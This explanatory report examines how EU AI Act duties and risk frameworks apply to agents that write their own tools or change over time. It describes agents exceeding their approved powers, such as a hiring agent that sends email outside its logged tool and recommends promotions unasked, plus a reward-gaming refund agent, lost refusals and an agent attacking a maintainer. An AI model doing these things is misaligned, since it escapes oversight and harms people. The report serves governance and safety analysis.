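# How AI regulation and standards cover agents that create tools or change over time

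## How agents make tools and change, and how risk-based rules work

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using other programs and with little human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process invoices and screen job applications. Some agents also change as they work by writing new programs for themselves, keeping notes on past tasks, rearranging their own procedures or, in research systems, retraining their underlying model. Most AI rules were developed for products that someone checks before release and that change little afterwards. Lawyers and engineers disagree about how well those rules fit an agent whose abilities may change after its maker has tested it.

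### The parts of an agent

Current agents are built around a language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights set during training. A model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when combined with a harness, which consists of the instructions the model receives, the memory it can consult, the tools it can call and the code that connects them. A tool is a piece of software that the agent can call to act or to fetch information, such as an email sender or a database query. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model and its harness, which it calls a "scaffold", because the two jointly determine what the agent does.

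The EU's AI Act, the main binding law on AI, does not define "agent". It regulates AI systems, a wider category that includes agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, therefore describe agents by what they do. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls outside software, carries out intermediate steps without asking, changes things in the world (for example, by sending an email or making a payment) and adjusts its plan to the results. They consider calling outside software the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

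Because the model decides what to do at each step, an agent that hasn't changed can still take different routes through the same task from one run to the next. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) report seeing routes that range from a handful of steps to thousands. Ren and colleagues count something as a change to the agent itself if it carries over into later tasks, even if someone may still undo it. A half-finished plan or the conversation so far doesn't count, because it shapes the next action but normally disappears when the task ends.

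### Four things that can change

A self-evolving agent changes its own model, memory, tools or workflow on the basis of experience. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write such an agent as a set of four parts:

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

Here M is the language model, mem the memory, T the tools and W the workflow. The agent attempts a task and leaves a record of its states and actions, τ. It then receives feedback, r, which may come from outside or from its own critique of its work. An update function f produces the next version of the agent:

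θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

In words, the agent after a task depends on the agent before the task, what it did and how that went. The function f runs again after each task, so after a hundred tasks the system in use results from both its original design and a hundred records that no developer wrote. The designer aims to choose f to maximize total utility over all the tasks, and utility usually means task performance. The formula has no separate term for safety, which counts only if someone builds it into the feedback or the utility.

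Changing the model means changing its weights. In Absolute-Zero, one of the research systems that Shao and colleagues examined, a single model sets itself coding problems, solves them, and trains on the results. Another, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by focusing on the parts of its runs where it failed. Ren and colleagues describe changing the weights as slow and expensive, and say it affects everything the model does.

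Memory changes how an agent acts by changing the text its model reads beforehand, without retraining the model's weights. SE-Agent distils strategies from its past attempts at coding problems. AgentNet stores whole runs, successful and failed, and gives the model the relevant ones when a new task arrives.

An agent's set of tools grows when the agent writes new ones or takes in code from public repositories such as GitHub. Its workflow is the order in which its steps, or several cooperating agents, run. AFlow searches through possible workflows, guided by their results on test problems. In one run by Shao and colleagues, AFlow started with a single step that generated an answer and ended with a workflow that made three independent attempts and then chose among them.

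Products on the market change themselves less deeply than these research systems do. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen coding products as of September 2026. Thirteen keep memories, skills or similar material from one session to the next. Only three allow lasting changes to the way the harness organises its work, and the entry for one of those includes features that the company has announced but may not have released. None is documented as updating its model's weights from a user's code. The reason is that a user can open a memory file and correct or delete it, while undoing a bad weight update means restoring an earlier copy of the model and losing every other change in the same batch. The products also differ in whether the user must approve a change before it is saved. Google's Gemini CLI holds its drafts of memories and skills until the user accepts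 them, while Anthropic's Claude Code writes its memory straight away and lets the user inspect and edit it afterwards.

### From a need to a stored tool

In tool creation, an agent writes a new tool during use and often keeps it for later. The need for the tool may become clear only partway through a task. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that begins with little more than a command line. After each step, the harness adds a short message that prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. On one problem, the agent had to deal with MARC files, a format for publication records that ordinary commands do not show in readable form. A developer choosing tools in advance would have had little reason to supply one for this format. The agent wrote a small program to print the files' contents legibly and used it to understand the fault it was meant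 to fix.

*Unifying Dynamic Tool Creation and Cross-Task Experience Sharing through Cognitive Memory Architecture* (2025) formally describes a loop in which an agent writes and tests code. The agent runs the code in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. If the run fails, the agent reads the error message and writes a new version, repeating this until the code executes successfully. Successful execution is a modest standard, because code can run without error and still contain a security flaw or do more than the task called for.

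Next, the agent wraps the finished code as a tool, with a fixed way of calling it, and adds it to its store. Many systems do this with the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to software. Some systems require checks at this point. Ren and colleagues describe one, AgentOrchestra, in which a new tool must pass validation and formal registration before it joins the active pool. On a later task, the model searches the available tools, finds the one it made and calls it as it would a tool from the developer. If the tool is a poor fit for the new task, the agent may revise it or start the loop again.

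How often agents make tools depends largely on what they are allowed to do. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 105 desktop computing tasks, giving them a command line and a folder to work in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one file of executable code in 89 of the tasks, or 84.8%. It made 776 such files and ran 192 of them more than once. This reuse took place within a task, and keeping tools from one task to the next would be a further step. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues called self-modification an emerging concern, because most agents that companies were using could not run code without constraints. The two findings are compatible, since agents that can run code freely will probably write tools, but many companies have not given them that freedom.

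Developers have a good reason to loosen the constraints, because agents do better with tools of their own. With the same Claude model, the agent built by Xia and colleagues solved 75.4% of the problems in a standard set of 500 software faults, compared with 70.6% for the plain version it extended. The average cost per problem rose from 56 to 68 cents. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol not to change files directly, the share of tasks it completed in full fell from 27.6% to 15.5%. That instruction ruled out ordinary file editing and note-keeping as well as tool creation, so the drop overstates how much tool creation alone helps.

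### Rules for systems and rules for organisations

Risk-based regulation and management frameworks both apply to agents that make tools or change over time. Risk-based regulation sets legal duties according to how risky a system or use is, and the AI Act is the leading example. A management framework is a set of practices, usually voluntary, that an organisation uses to find and handle risk.

Most duties under the AI Act depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider states for it. The provider is the party that develops a system and places it on the market, or puts it into service, under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act as a combination of outright bans and a set of checks modelled on EU product safety law. The bans cover a short list of practices, and the checks apply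 to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside testing under other EU law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education, law enforcement and employment.

The classification depends on how an agent is used, whatever its technology. Nannini and colleagues compare an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. Both may run on the same model and tool-calling code, but the CV screener is subject to the full set of high-risk duties, while the summariser is subject only to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

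Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. After release, the provider must also collect and review evidence on the system (post-market monitoring). These duties do not apply yet. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), EU legislators agreed on a new timetable in May 2026, under which the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

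The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. Those rules have applied since August 2025. The maker of such a model must document it, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have further duties, including adversarial testing and incident reporting. A model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations or if the European Commission designates it. An agent can therefore be subject to two sets of rules, one for the model and one for the system around it, with a different company responsible for each. Nannini and colleagues note that most agents run on models from a few outside suppliers.

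Management frameworks focus on how an organisation handles AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) in January 2023, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Adoption is voluntary and does not lead to certification. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, requires an organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities and assess risks for its AI, and to repeat a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. Accredited auditors can certify an organisation against it, typically for three years with a yearly follow-up.

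Dhiman warns against treating these instruments as interchangeable. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about how an organisation runs its processes, but it does not establish that a particular system can lawfully be sold. The Act also mostly sets a system's risk class in advance, from a list of uses, whereas under the NIST framework an organisation assesses risk in context and measures it again as conditions change. The NIST approach seems better suited to an agent that keeps changing, but it is voluntary.

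### A hiring agent

In a hypothetical case, a software company builds a hiring agent on another firm's general-purpose model and sells it under its own name. The company's one stated purpose for the agent is to rank job applicants' CVs against the requirements of a vacancy. The agent has three approved tools when the company assesses it for that purpose before release. One reads applications in the employer's recruitment database, one books interviews in a calendar, and one sends email and logs every message. An employer buys the agent and starts using it. Over the following months, four things happen.

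(a) The agent picks among its three tools. Which ones it calls, and in what order, varies from vacancy to vacancy.

(b) It stores which of its suggested candidates recruiters interviewed and which they passed over, and it uses these notes when it ranks the next batch.

(c) The agent writes a helper program that sends email directly, outside the approved email tool. Kaptein and colleagues give this as an example of an agent changing its own abilities in a way nobody anticipated at the design stage. The agent tests the helper, stores it and reuses it for later vacancies. Messages sent this way do not appear in the approved tool's log.

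(d) It begins to recommend promotions, adding to its reports the names of current employees who might move up. Nobody at the software company or the employer told it to, and the company's statement of purpose does not mention promotions. The underlying model's weights have not changed since the assessment.

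## What goes wrong when agents build tools or learn in use

An agent that changes in use can become less safe even if nobody attacks it and its developer tested it properly. Shao and colleagues call this "misevolution". In September 2025 they published experiments on the four parts of an agent that can change: its tools, memory, model and workflow. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and language models judged many of the outcomes, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to today's products. Several teams ran related tests in 2026, on newer models or with different methods, and most found the same kinds of failure.

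### Flawed tools, and sound tools in the wrong place

An agent usually writes a tool to finish its current task, and it may leave out a security check because that task doesn't need one. If the agent stores the tool and reuses it, the check will still be missing in later tasks, where the input may come from an attacker.

Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different known type of software vulnerability. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking a compressed archive into a folder, and the agent could write and store a tool for it. The second looked similar but was risky. In the archive example, the new archive might contain something harmful. The researchers then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge from the record of the second task whether the agent had acted safely.

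Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. (The paper's introduction gives a general figure of "over 76%", but in the results table only GPT-4o reached 76% and no model exceeded it.) In slightly more than half of the unsafe cases, the stored tool was flawed. In the rest, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a precaution that the new task required.

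The test has only 25 tasks, so each one moves a model's score by four percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the runs, including its own, and had the best result. The agents' instructions offered a reward for creating helpful tools, which probably increased the number of tools they made.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from February 2026, contains the closest replication, a test of the same size and design on eleven newer models. Unsafe reuse ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and averaged about 43%. This average can't be compared directly with the earlier 65.5%, because the later test counted a failure only if the agent had reused its stored tool. By that definition, all eleven models scored zero before they could store tools. Newer models have since overtaken these eleven too.

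A tool can also cause harm without faulty code. In one of five further cases that Shao and colleagues wrote by hand, an agent made a tool to remove personal details from a customer database. The tool deleted names and phone numbers, as the user had asked. The agent later used it on medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which might identify the patients. In another case, an agent shares a promotional poster through a public link and is then asked to share a draft financial report with a company's board. Scanning either tool when the agent first stored it would have found little, because the danger comes from the second set of data.

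Agents can write flawed tools even when the tools are meant for security. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in November in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*. Their system, EVOLVE, writes small programs that check whether another agent's planned actions are safe, then keeps these programs and merges them with ones it wrote earlier. The team examined newly written tools for ten common classes of software weakness, again with a language model as judge. On average, more than 20% of the tools were flawed when DeepSeek or GPT-4o wrote them. For tasks involving internet-connected devices, half of GPT-4o's tools were flawed.

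Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may prioritize detecting the risk over writing robust code. EVOLVE's tool reuse rate averaged over 50%, so a tool with an undetected flaw would probably be used again. A separate auditing step cut the share of flawed tools from 44.78% to 8.20% among DeepSeek's tools for programming tasks. These figures count weaknesses in code, though, which attackers may never find or exploit.

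### Harmful code from outside

An agent that takes a tool from a public repository also takes any harmful code hidden in the tool, and may later run that code with whatever access it has.

Shao and colleagues tested whether models would notice malicious code. They inserted it in various ways into eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 samples, then gave six models the text of each sample and asked them to package it as a tool. The best performer, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, refused 27 samples (7.28%). GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B each refused one.

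This is partly because the models were told to rely mainly on the project's readme file, which describes what the software does, and to treat the code, which contained the malicious material, as reference. When the researchers added a warning to assess the project's safety and refuse if it was unsafe, Qwen3-235B's refusals rose to 69.0%, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. The models could evidently spot much of the harmful code when asked to look for it, but they still accepted nearly a third of the samples. The test stopped at packaging, so it measured only whether a model accepted the software, not whether the software later did damage.

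The February replication also used 371 samples. Without a warning, its eleven models adopted between 82% and 95% of the doctored projects. A safety reminder then separated them sharply:

| Model | Doctored projects adopted, no reminder | With reminder | Unsafe reuse of own tools, no reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 2.7% | 56% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 3.1% | 40% | 40% |
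| GPT-5.2 | 83.7% | 20.8% | 24% | 20% |
| Kimi K2 | 88.2% | 86.8% | 40% | 52% |

The reminder nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4.5's problem with outside code but did not affect its reuse of its own tools. This may be because malicious code looks suspicious once a model examines it, whereas the model's own code looks ordinary even when a check is missing. The harness also had a large effect. Gemini 3 Pro adopted almost all of the doctored projects or almost none, depending on a few sentences of instructions that a developer might leave out.

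### Safety lost through experience

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as writing malicious software. Shao and colleagues measured what happens to those refusals when other parts of an agent change. They gave several agents the same 160 requests for malicious software before and after each had improved itself on ordinary work, and GPT-4o scored the answers.

| What changed | Agent | Refused before | Refused after | Refused after, with a safety reminder |
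|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SE-Agent, on Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Model weights | Absolute-Zero Coder, 7B | 31.3% | 0.6% | – |
| Model weights | Absolute-Zero Coder, 14B | 32.5% | 5.0% | – |
| Workflow | AFlow, on Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The memory result is the most striking, because the model initially refused nearly every harmful request and its weights never changed. SE-Agent did three rounds of work on 50 software faults and stored the strategies it drew from them. Given those notes, the model stopped refusing almost half of the harmful requests. The share of requests that produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and about a quarter of the answers neither refused nor succeeded.

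Notes on fixing software can make a model more willing to write malware. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up experience from harmless tasks only and then gave them harmful ones. All seven models they tested became less safe on all three sets of tests. On harmful web-browsing tasks, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 17% to 23% and GPT-4o's from 37% to 50%. Zhao and colleagues argue that stored experience pushes a model towards acting because it is almost entirely about how to get things done and contains hardly any examples of declining.

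A longer prompt can also degrade a model's behaviour, so the researchers ran a control that replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. In this test, GPT-4o's unsafe rate rose from 37% to 51% with the stored experience but only to 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the memories was responsible. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a separate set of tests, removing an agent's accumulated memory also substantially reduced unsafe answers.

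An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent over 100 conversations, storing the customer's rating after each one, and tested it with ten queries after every ten conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly collapsed. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. A safety review at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, though this was one simulated agent and ten queries give only a coarse measurement.

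The February report tested eleven newer models on 40 cases of this kind, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In the customer-service cases, ten of the models behaved unsafely 90% to 100% of the time with the history, and at most 10% of the time without it. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any of the 40 cases. Because the researchers designed the histories to reward bad behaviour, the test doesn't show how often such histories arise in ordinary use.

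Agents increasingly store experience as "skills", which are saved procedures they can reuse, sometimes with code attached. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on skill collections that change over time, 103 of them from 2026. A saved procedure can carry harm from one user's request into another's. For example, a user might tell a coding agent to set up a project so that it sends private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard set-up. If another user later asks only for the standard set-up, their project will also send private settings to that address.

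In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave agents a mixture of harmful and harmless tasks, deleted everything except the saved skills, and then set three new harmless tasks. They tested 21 pairings of an agent and a skill-writing method. In all 21, the agent saved at least one unsafe skill; in 19, it retrieved one during the new tasks; and in 15, it caused harm by following one. The agents included Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but all ran on the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.7, so the results don't show how those products behave as sold.

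When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues found that harmless experience was enough to make agents less safe, but they tested a different behavior, whether an agent would carry out a harmful request. Mao and colleagues tested whether an agent would do harm when the request was innocent, which mostly required a bad example in its past. In two combinations they examined more closely, three harmful tasks were enough to raise later harm from 16.0% to 35.3%.

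### Retraining and rearranged workflows

An agent that retrains its own model can more permanently lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The Absolute-Zero models in the table lost theirs after training on coding problems they set themselves, though those problems contained no explicitly harmful material. Shao and colleagues tested four such models, and all four became less safe on every test, with larger drops on requests for malware than on general harmful requests. On one standard test set, the smaller general model's share of safe answers fell from 64.0% to 59.5%, and further safety training raised it only to 62.75%.

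SEAgent showed a similar loss of safety when operating a computer. Its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% on a selection of 140 tasks. After retraining, it no longer avoided clicking on fraudulent websites. Absolute-Zero's safety declined gradually over the 200 training steps that the researchers tracked, unlike the sudden break in the customer-service test. For commercial products, retraining is a more distant concern than memory, since none of the products that Zhou and colleagues listed is documented as using it.

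Workflow changes are closer to what companies might deploy, and harder to recognise as a safety matter. AFlow's final workflow picked the best of three attempts, which is a sensible way to write better code. When the request was for malware, the selection step tended to choose the most detailed attempt. In one example, it chose an answer that performed a harmful function over one that only imitated it. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Someone who reviewed the workflow without running it would have seen nothing to suggest a risk.

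### Powers that nobody approved

A developer decides what an agent may do partly by choosing its tools. An agent that writes its own tools can add to that set. Even if the new tool is secure and suited to its task, and the agent refuses harmful requests as reliably as before, the agent can now do something that nobody considered when they approved it. The hiring agent's email helper is an example.

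*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons why such powers may build up. The first is a "capability ratchet", in which the agent keeps tools that prove useful, so the range of things it can do grows and seldom shrinks. The second applies to agents that can rewrite their own structure. If that structure includes the permission checks, the agent can change them while improving its performance.

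In a survey published in June 2026, Lin and colleagues divided a self-evolving agent into five parts and its cycle of change into five stages, then rated the security threat in each of the 25 combinations. They judged that 17 threats were critical and had no effective defence, seven had inadequate defences and one had a partial remedy. These ratings are expert judgements about what an attacker could do, not estimates of how often harm occurs. Later work suggests that some of the ratings are too bleak. Yang and colleagues' audit removed most of the flawed tools in the cases above, and Mao and colleagues cut harm in later sessions from 21.3% to 4.0% by checking skills both when an agent saved them and when it retrieved them.

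The survey's point about persistence is better supported. An attack on an ordinary agent normally ends with the session, but a self-evolving agent can write the attacker's instructions into its memory or tools. In trials on Hermes, an open-source agent built to improve itself, all 40 of the team's test attacks persisted this way. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey from October 2026, adds that controls that block a harmful action usually don't remove the memory or workflow that prompted it.

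There is less evidence on unapproved powers than on the other hazards. Lu and colleagues' desktop tests showed that the ability to make tools is common. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* likewise describes agents on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, as installing tools when they need them. But neither source measures how often an agent in commercial use gains a power that its provider or deployer would have refused.

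### Two incidents in 2025 and 2026

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) cites two real cases, now familiar in commentary on AI law, as agent failures. It is less clear that either involved an agent that had changed.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, and that a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon rejects that explanation and attributes the interruption to a person's mistake in setting access controls, which it says could have caused the same problem with any developer tool. It also says the interruption affected one service, used for tracking costs, in one of its 39 regions. Gardhouse and Oueslati call it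 a "regional outage", which suggests a wider interruption than Amazon describes.

Neither version involves a tool Kiro had written or a change in its behaviour over time. If Amazon is right, a person had given Kiro too much access, which is a familiar kind of security failure. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

In the second incident, in February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw submitted a code contribution to the Python charting library Matplotlib, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh, according to Willison (2026). The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. The operator described supervising the agent with messages of five to ten words.

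Drift might have played a part here. At the start of each session, OpenClaw agents read a file describing their personality. This agent's file included an invitation to update the text as it learned and an instruction not to back down when it was right. The operator didn't know when that instruction had been added. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human wrote the post. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote some of the combative lines and the agent added others. Nobody has published a record of the edits, so the drift remains unproven. Self-made tools don't appear to have mattered, since the agent published through GitHub's ordinary command-line program.

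Apart from incidents during companies' own testing, the case for worrying about self-made tools rests mostly on experiments. These are good evidence that the failures can happen and that current methods of building agents don't reliably prevent them, but much weaker evidence of how often the failures harm people.

### The five hazards

Each hazard could arise in the hiring agent:

1. Insecure self-made tools. The agent's email helper works, but it lacks a security check, and an outsider can use it to obtain applicants' details.
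2. Sound tools in the wrong setting. The agent writes a tool to publish job adverts through a public link and later uses it to share interview notes.
3. Harmful outside code. The agent adopts a free program for reading CVs, and hidden code in the program copies the CVs to a stranger.
4. Safety lost through changes to memory, model or workflow. The agent's notes on which candidates recruiters interviewed teach it to repeat their biases, although it passed a test for bias before release.
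5. Powers that nobody approved. The agent now sends email outside the approved tool and recommends promotions.

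## The view that existing EU law already covers these agents

The European Commission takes the view that the AI Act needs no special category for agents (*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, a page on its help site for companies). An agent typically contains a general-purpose model. It also has some form of interface, which makes the whole an AI system. The Act's rules for general-purpose models and its rules for AI systems therefore both apply.

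Lawyers and researchers outside the Commission read the law the same way. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for the non-profit The Future Society, Staes-Polet describes two layers of duties, one for the model and one for the system. But Staes-Polet adds that it is an open question which agents count as high-risk, the category to which most of the Act's safety duties apply.

### A definition that includes change

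Under the Act, an AI system runs on machines, can work with some degree of independence from people, and "may exhibit adaptiveness" once it is in use. The system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions or content, that can influence physical or virtual environments. (The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, part of an annotated edition of the Act, gives the full wording.) The hiring agent meets every part of this definition. Because of the word "may", the definition covers systems that never change as well as systems that change every day, so a provider can't argue that its agent has left the law's scope by learning.

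There is a good case for leaving the wording this general. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before companies were selling agents built on language models, so a list of the architectures known then would have missed them. The Commission notes that people use "agent" for different kinds of software and that the boundary between agents and other AI is still changing. A legal category for agents would probably cause disputes at first about what belongs in it, and a company might avoid the rules by calling its product an assistant or an automated workflow.

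In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which added a list of technologies for one narrow purpose. The list, in a new annex, lets outside testing bodies specify which kinds of AI system they are competent to assess. It has entries for systems that process text, systems that learn from their environment and generative AI. The last entry is for "emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The list needed this catch-all entry from the day it appeared, which is some support for keeping the rest of the Act technology-neutral.

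However, the definition determines only whether the Act applies, and a provider's obligations depend on which class the system falls into.

### What the provider of a high-risk agent must do

The hiring agent is high-risk, because its provider intends it for recruitment. Four of the resulting duties bear most directly on agents that make tools or change. (Another, human oversight under Article 14, raises problems of its own.)

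**Risk management.** Under *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" for the system's whole life. It has to:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- estimate those risks, and the risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
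- evaluate any further risks that appear in data collected after release;
- adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

The provider must also test the system before release, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

This duty covers insecure self-made tools, sound tools used in the wrong setting and, less certainly, powers that nobody approved. Experiments on flawed tools have been published, so a provider that lets its agent write and keep tools can hardly call the risk unforeseeable. The provider would have to remove the risk through design as far as is technically feasible, for example by switching tool creation off or having a person approve each new tool. It would then have to control the risk that design could not remove, and judge any risk that still remained to be acceptable.

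The article can be read to cover risks that first show up after release. A narrow reading would leave them out, because the step on adopting measures refers only to risks identified in the first step. But a later paragraph on eliminating or reducing risks refers to all the steps, and the process repeats, so a risk discovered in one round is a known risk in the next. A more serious limit is that the article concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. That shouldn't excuse the provider from much when an agent makes its own tools, since the provider gave the agent the means to make them.

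A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition of the article, the logs must capture events relevant to identifying new risks or a substantial modification (a change that may require a fresh assessment), to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's own monitoring.

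The hiring agent's email helper, for example, bypasses the approved tool's log. A provider that relied on each approved tool to keep its own records would therefore lose track of the agent as soon as it wrote a new tool. To comply, the provider would probably have to put the logging in the harness, which could record each new piece of code and each outgoing connection whichever tool the agent used. Logging there would reveal unapproved powers, but somebody would still have to read the logs and act on them.

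Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, contains the Act's most direct rule on systems that learn, in the European Commission's text. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, its provider must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The hiring agent's notes on past candidates could create such a loop. If recruiters pass over older applicants, the agent records that and ranks the next older applicants lower. Recruiters then interview fewer of them, and the agent's records of those decisions reinforce the bias.

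Other losses of safety fit this rule less well. The coding agent tested by Shao and colleagues began to accept more requests for malware, and biased output was not obviously the cause. If such an agent were high-risk, its provider would instead have to meet the article's general requirement that a system perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. A regulator could argue that an agent that no longer refuses dangerous requests has become less robust, but the article doesn't settle the point.

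The cybersecurity rules are a closer match for harmful outside code. The system must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must also guard against named attacks, including poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. A free CV reader that secretly copies applicants' CVs to a stranger would seem to be an attack on confidentiality, even though the agent fetched the program.

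Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that these provisions demand resilience against disruptions to performance, but also identify legal shortcomings in the provisions and practical difficulties in applying them. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has started on the practical side with its *Robustness guideline*, which has a section on how systems that continue to learn can degrade and on plans for mitigating this.

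*Article 72* of the Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires post-market monitoring. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. Where relevant, the analysis must include the system's interaction with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, in the Act's preamble, extends this analysis to interaction with other devices and software, and describes monitoring as key to dealing in good time with risks from systems that continue to learn.

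Monitoring is the main protection against hazards that develop after release, such as an agent starting to use an otherwise sound tool on sensitive data or gradually changing how it ranks people. Its effectiveness depends on how often the provider checks. A provider tracking refunds daily would probably have noticed the simulated customer-service agent's sudden turn to refunds, which a yearly check could have missed for months. The article requires monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks, which implies closer attention to an agent that rewrites parts of itself, but it sets no frequency.

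Together, these duties support the Commission's view more strongly than the definition does. They apply for as long as the system exists, whether or not the Act mentions tool creation, and they become more demanding the more an agent changes. The provider of a fixed agent can rely on its original tests for a long time, but a provider whose agent writes tools every week must keep showing that the agent is safe, and can switch off tool creation if it can't show this.

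### What the maker of the model must do

The second layer concerns the general-purpose model inside the agent, and its strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission states that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive in whether to designate it as one of these, citing a criterion in Annex XIII, point (e). A model trained with less computing power than the Act's threshold could therefore still face the strictest rules because it works well as an agent.

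Makers of these models can show that they are complying by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies to models and not to the systems built on them. But makers who follow it should also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture and other software that a model may be built into. The Commission cites several passages of the Code as evidence that it deals with agents. These include appendices, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in its *Safety & Security Chapter*.

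When a maker looks for systemic risks, it must consider sources of risk including the model's "capabilities to operate autonomously" (Appendix 1.3.1, point 5) and its "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" (point 7). It must also consider the conditions in which the model will work, including its "access to tools" (Appendix 1.3.3, point 1), the level of human oversight (point 4) and "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" (point 12).

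Appendix 3.2, on testing, is probably the most useful of the cited passages. A maker must test its model in conditions that match the expected use, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access", where scaffolding means the harness. If the maker knows that customers run similar models in agents that can write and execute code, and it can't rule out the same use of its own model, it should test the model in that kind of agent, not only in a plain chat window. The tests must also match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study.

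The last passage, Measure 5.1, point 7, is much weaker. It lists "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways of identifying models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents, as one example of a safety measure. A maker must take measures appropriate to the risk, but doesn't have to include this one.

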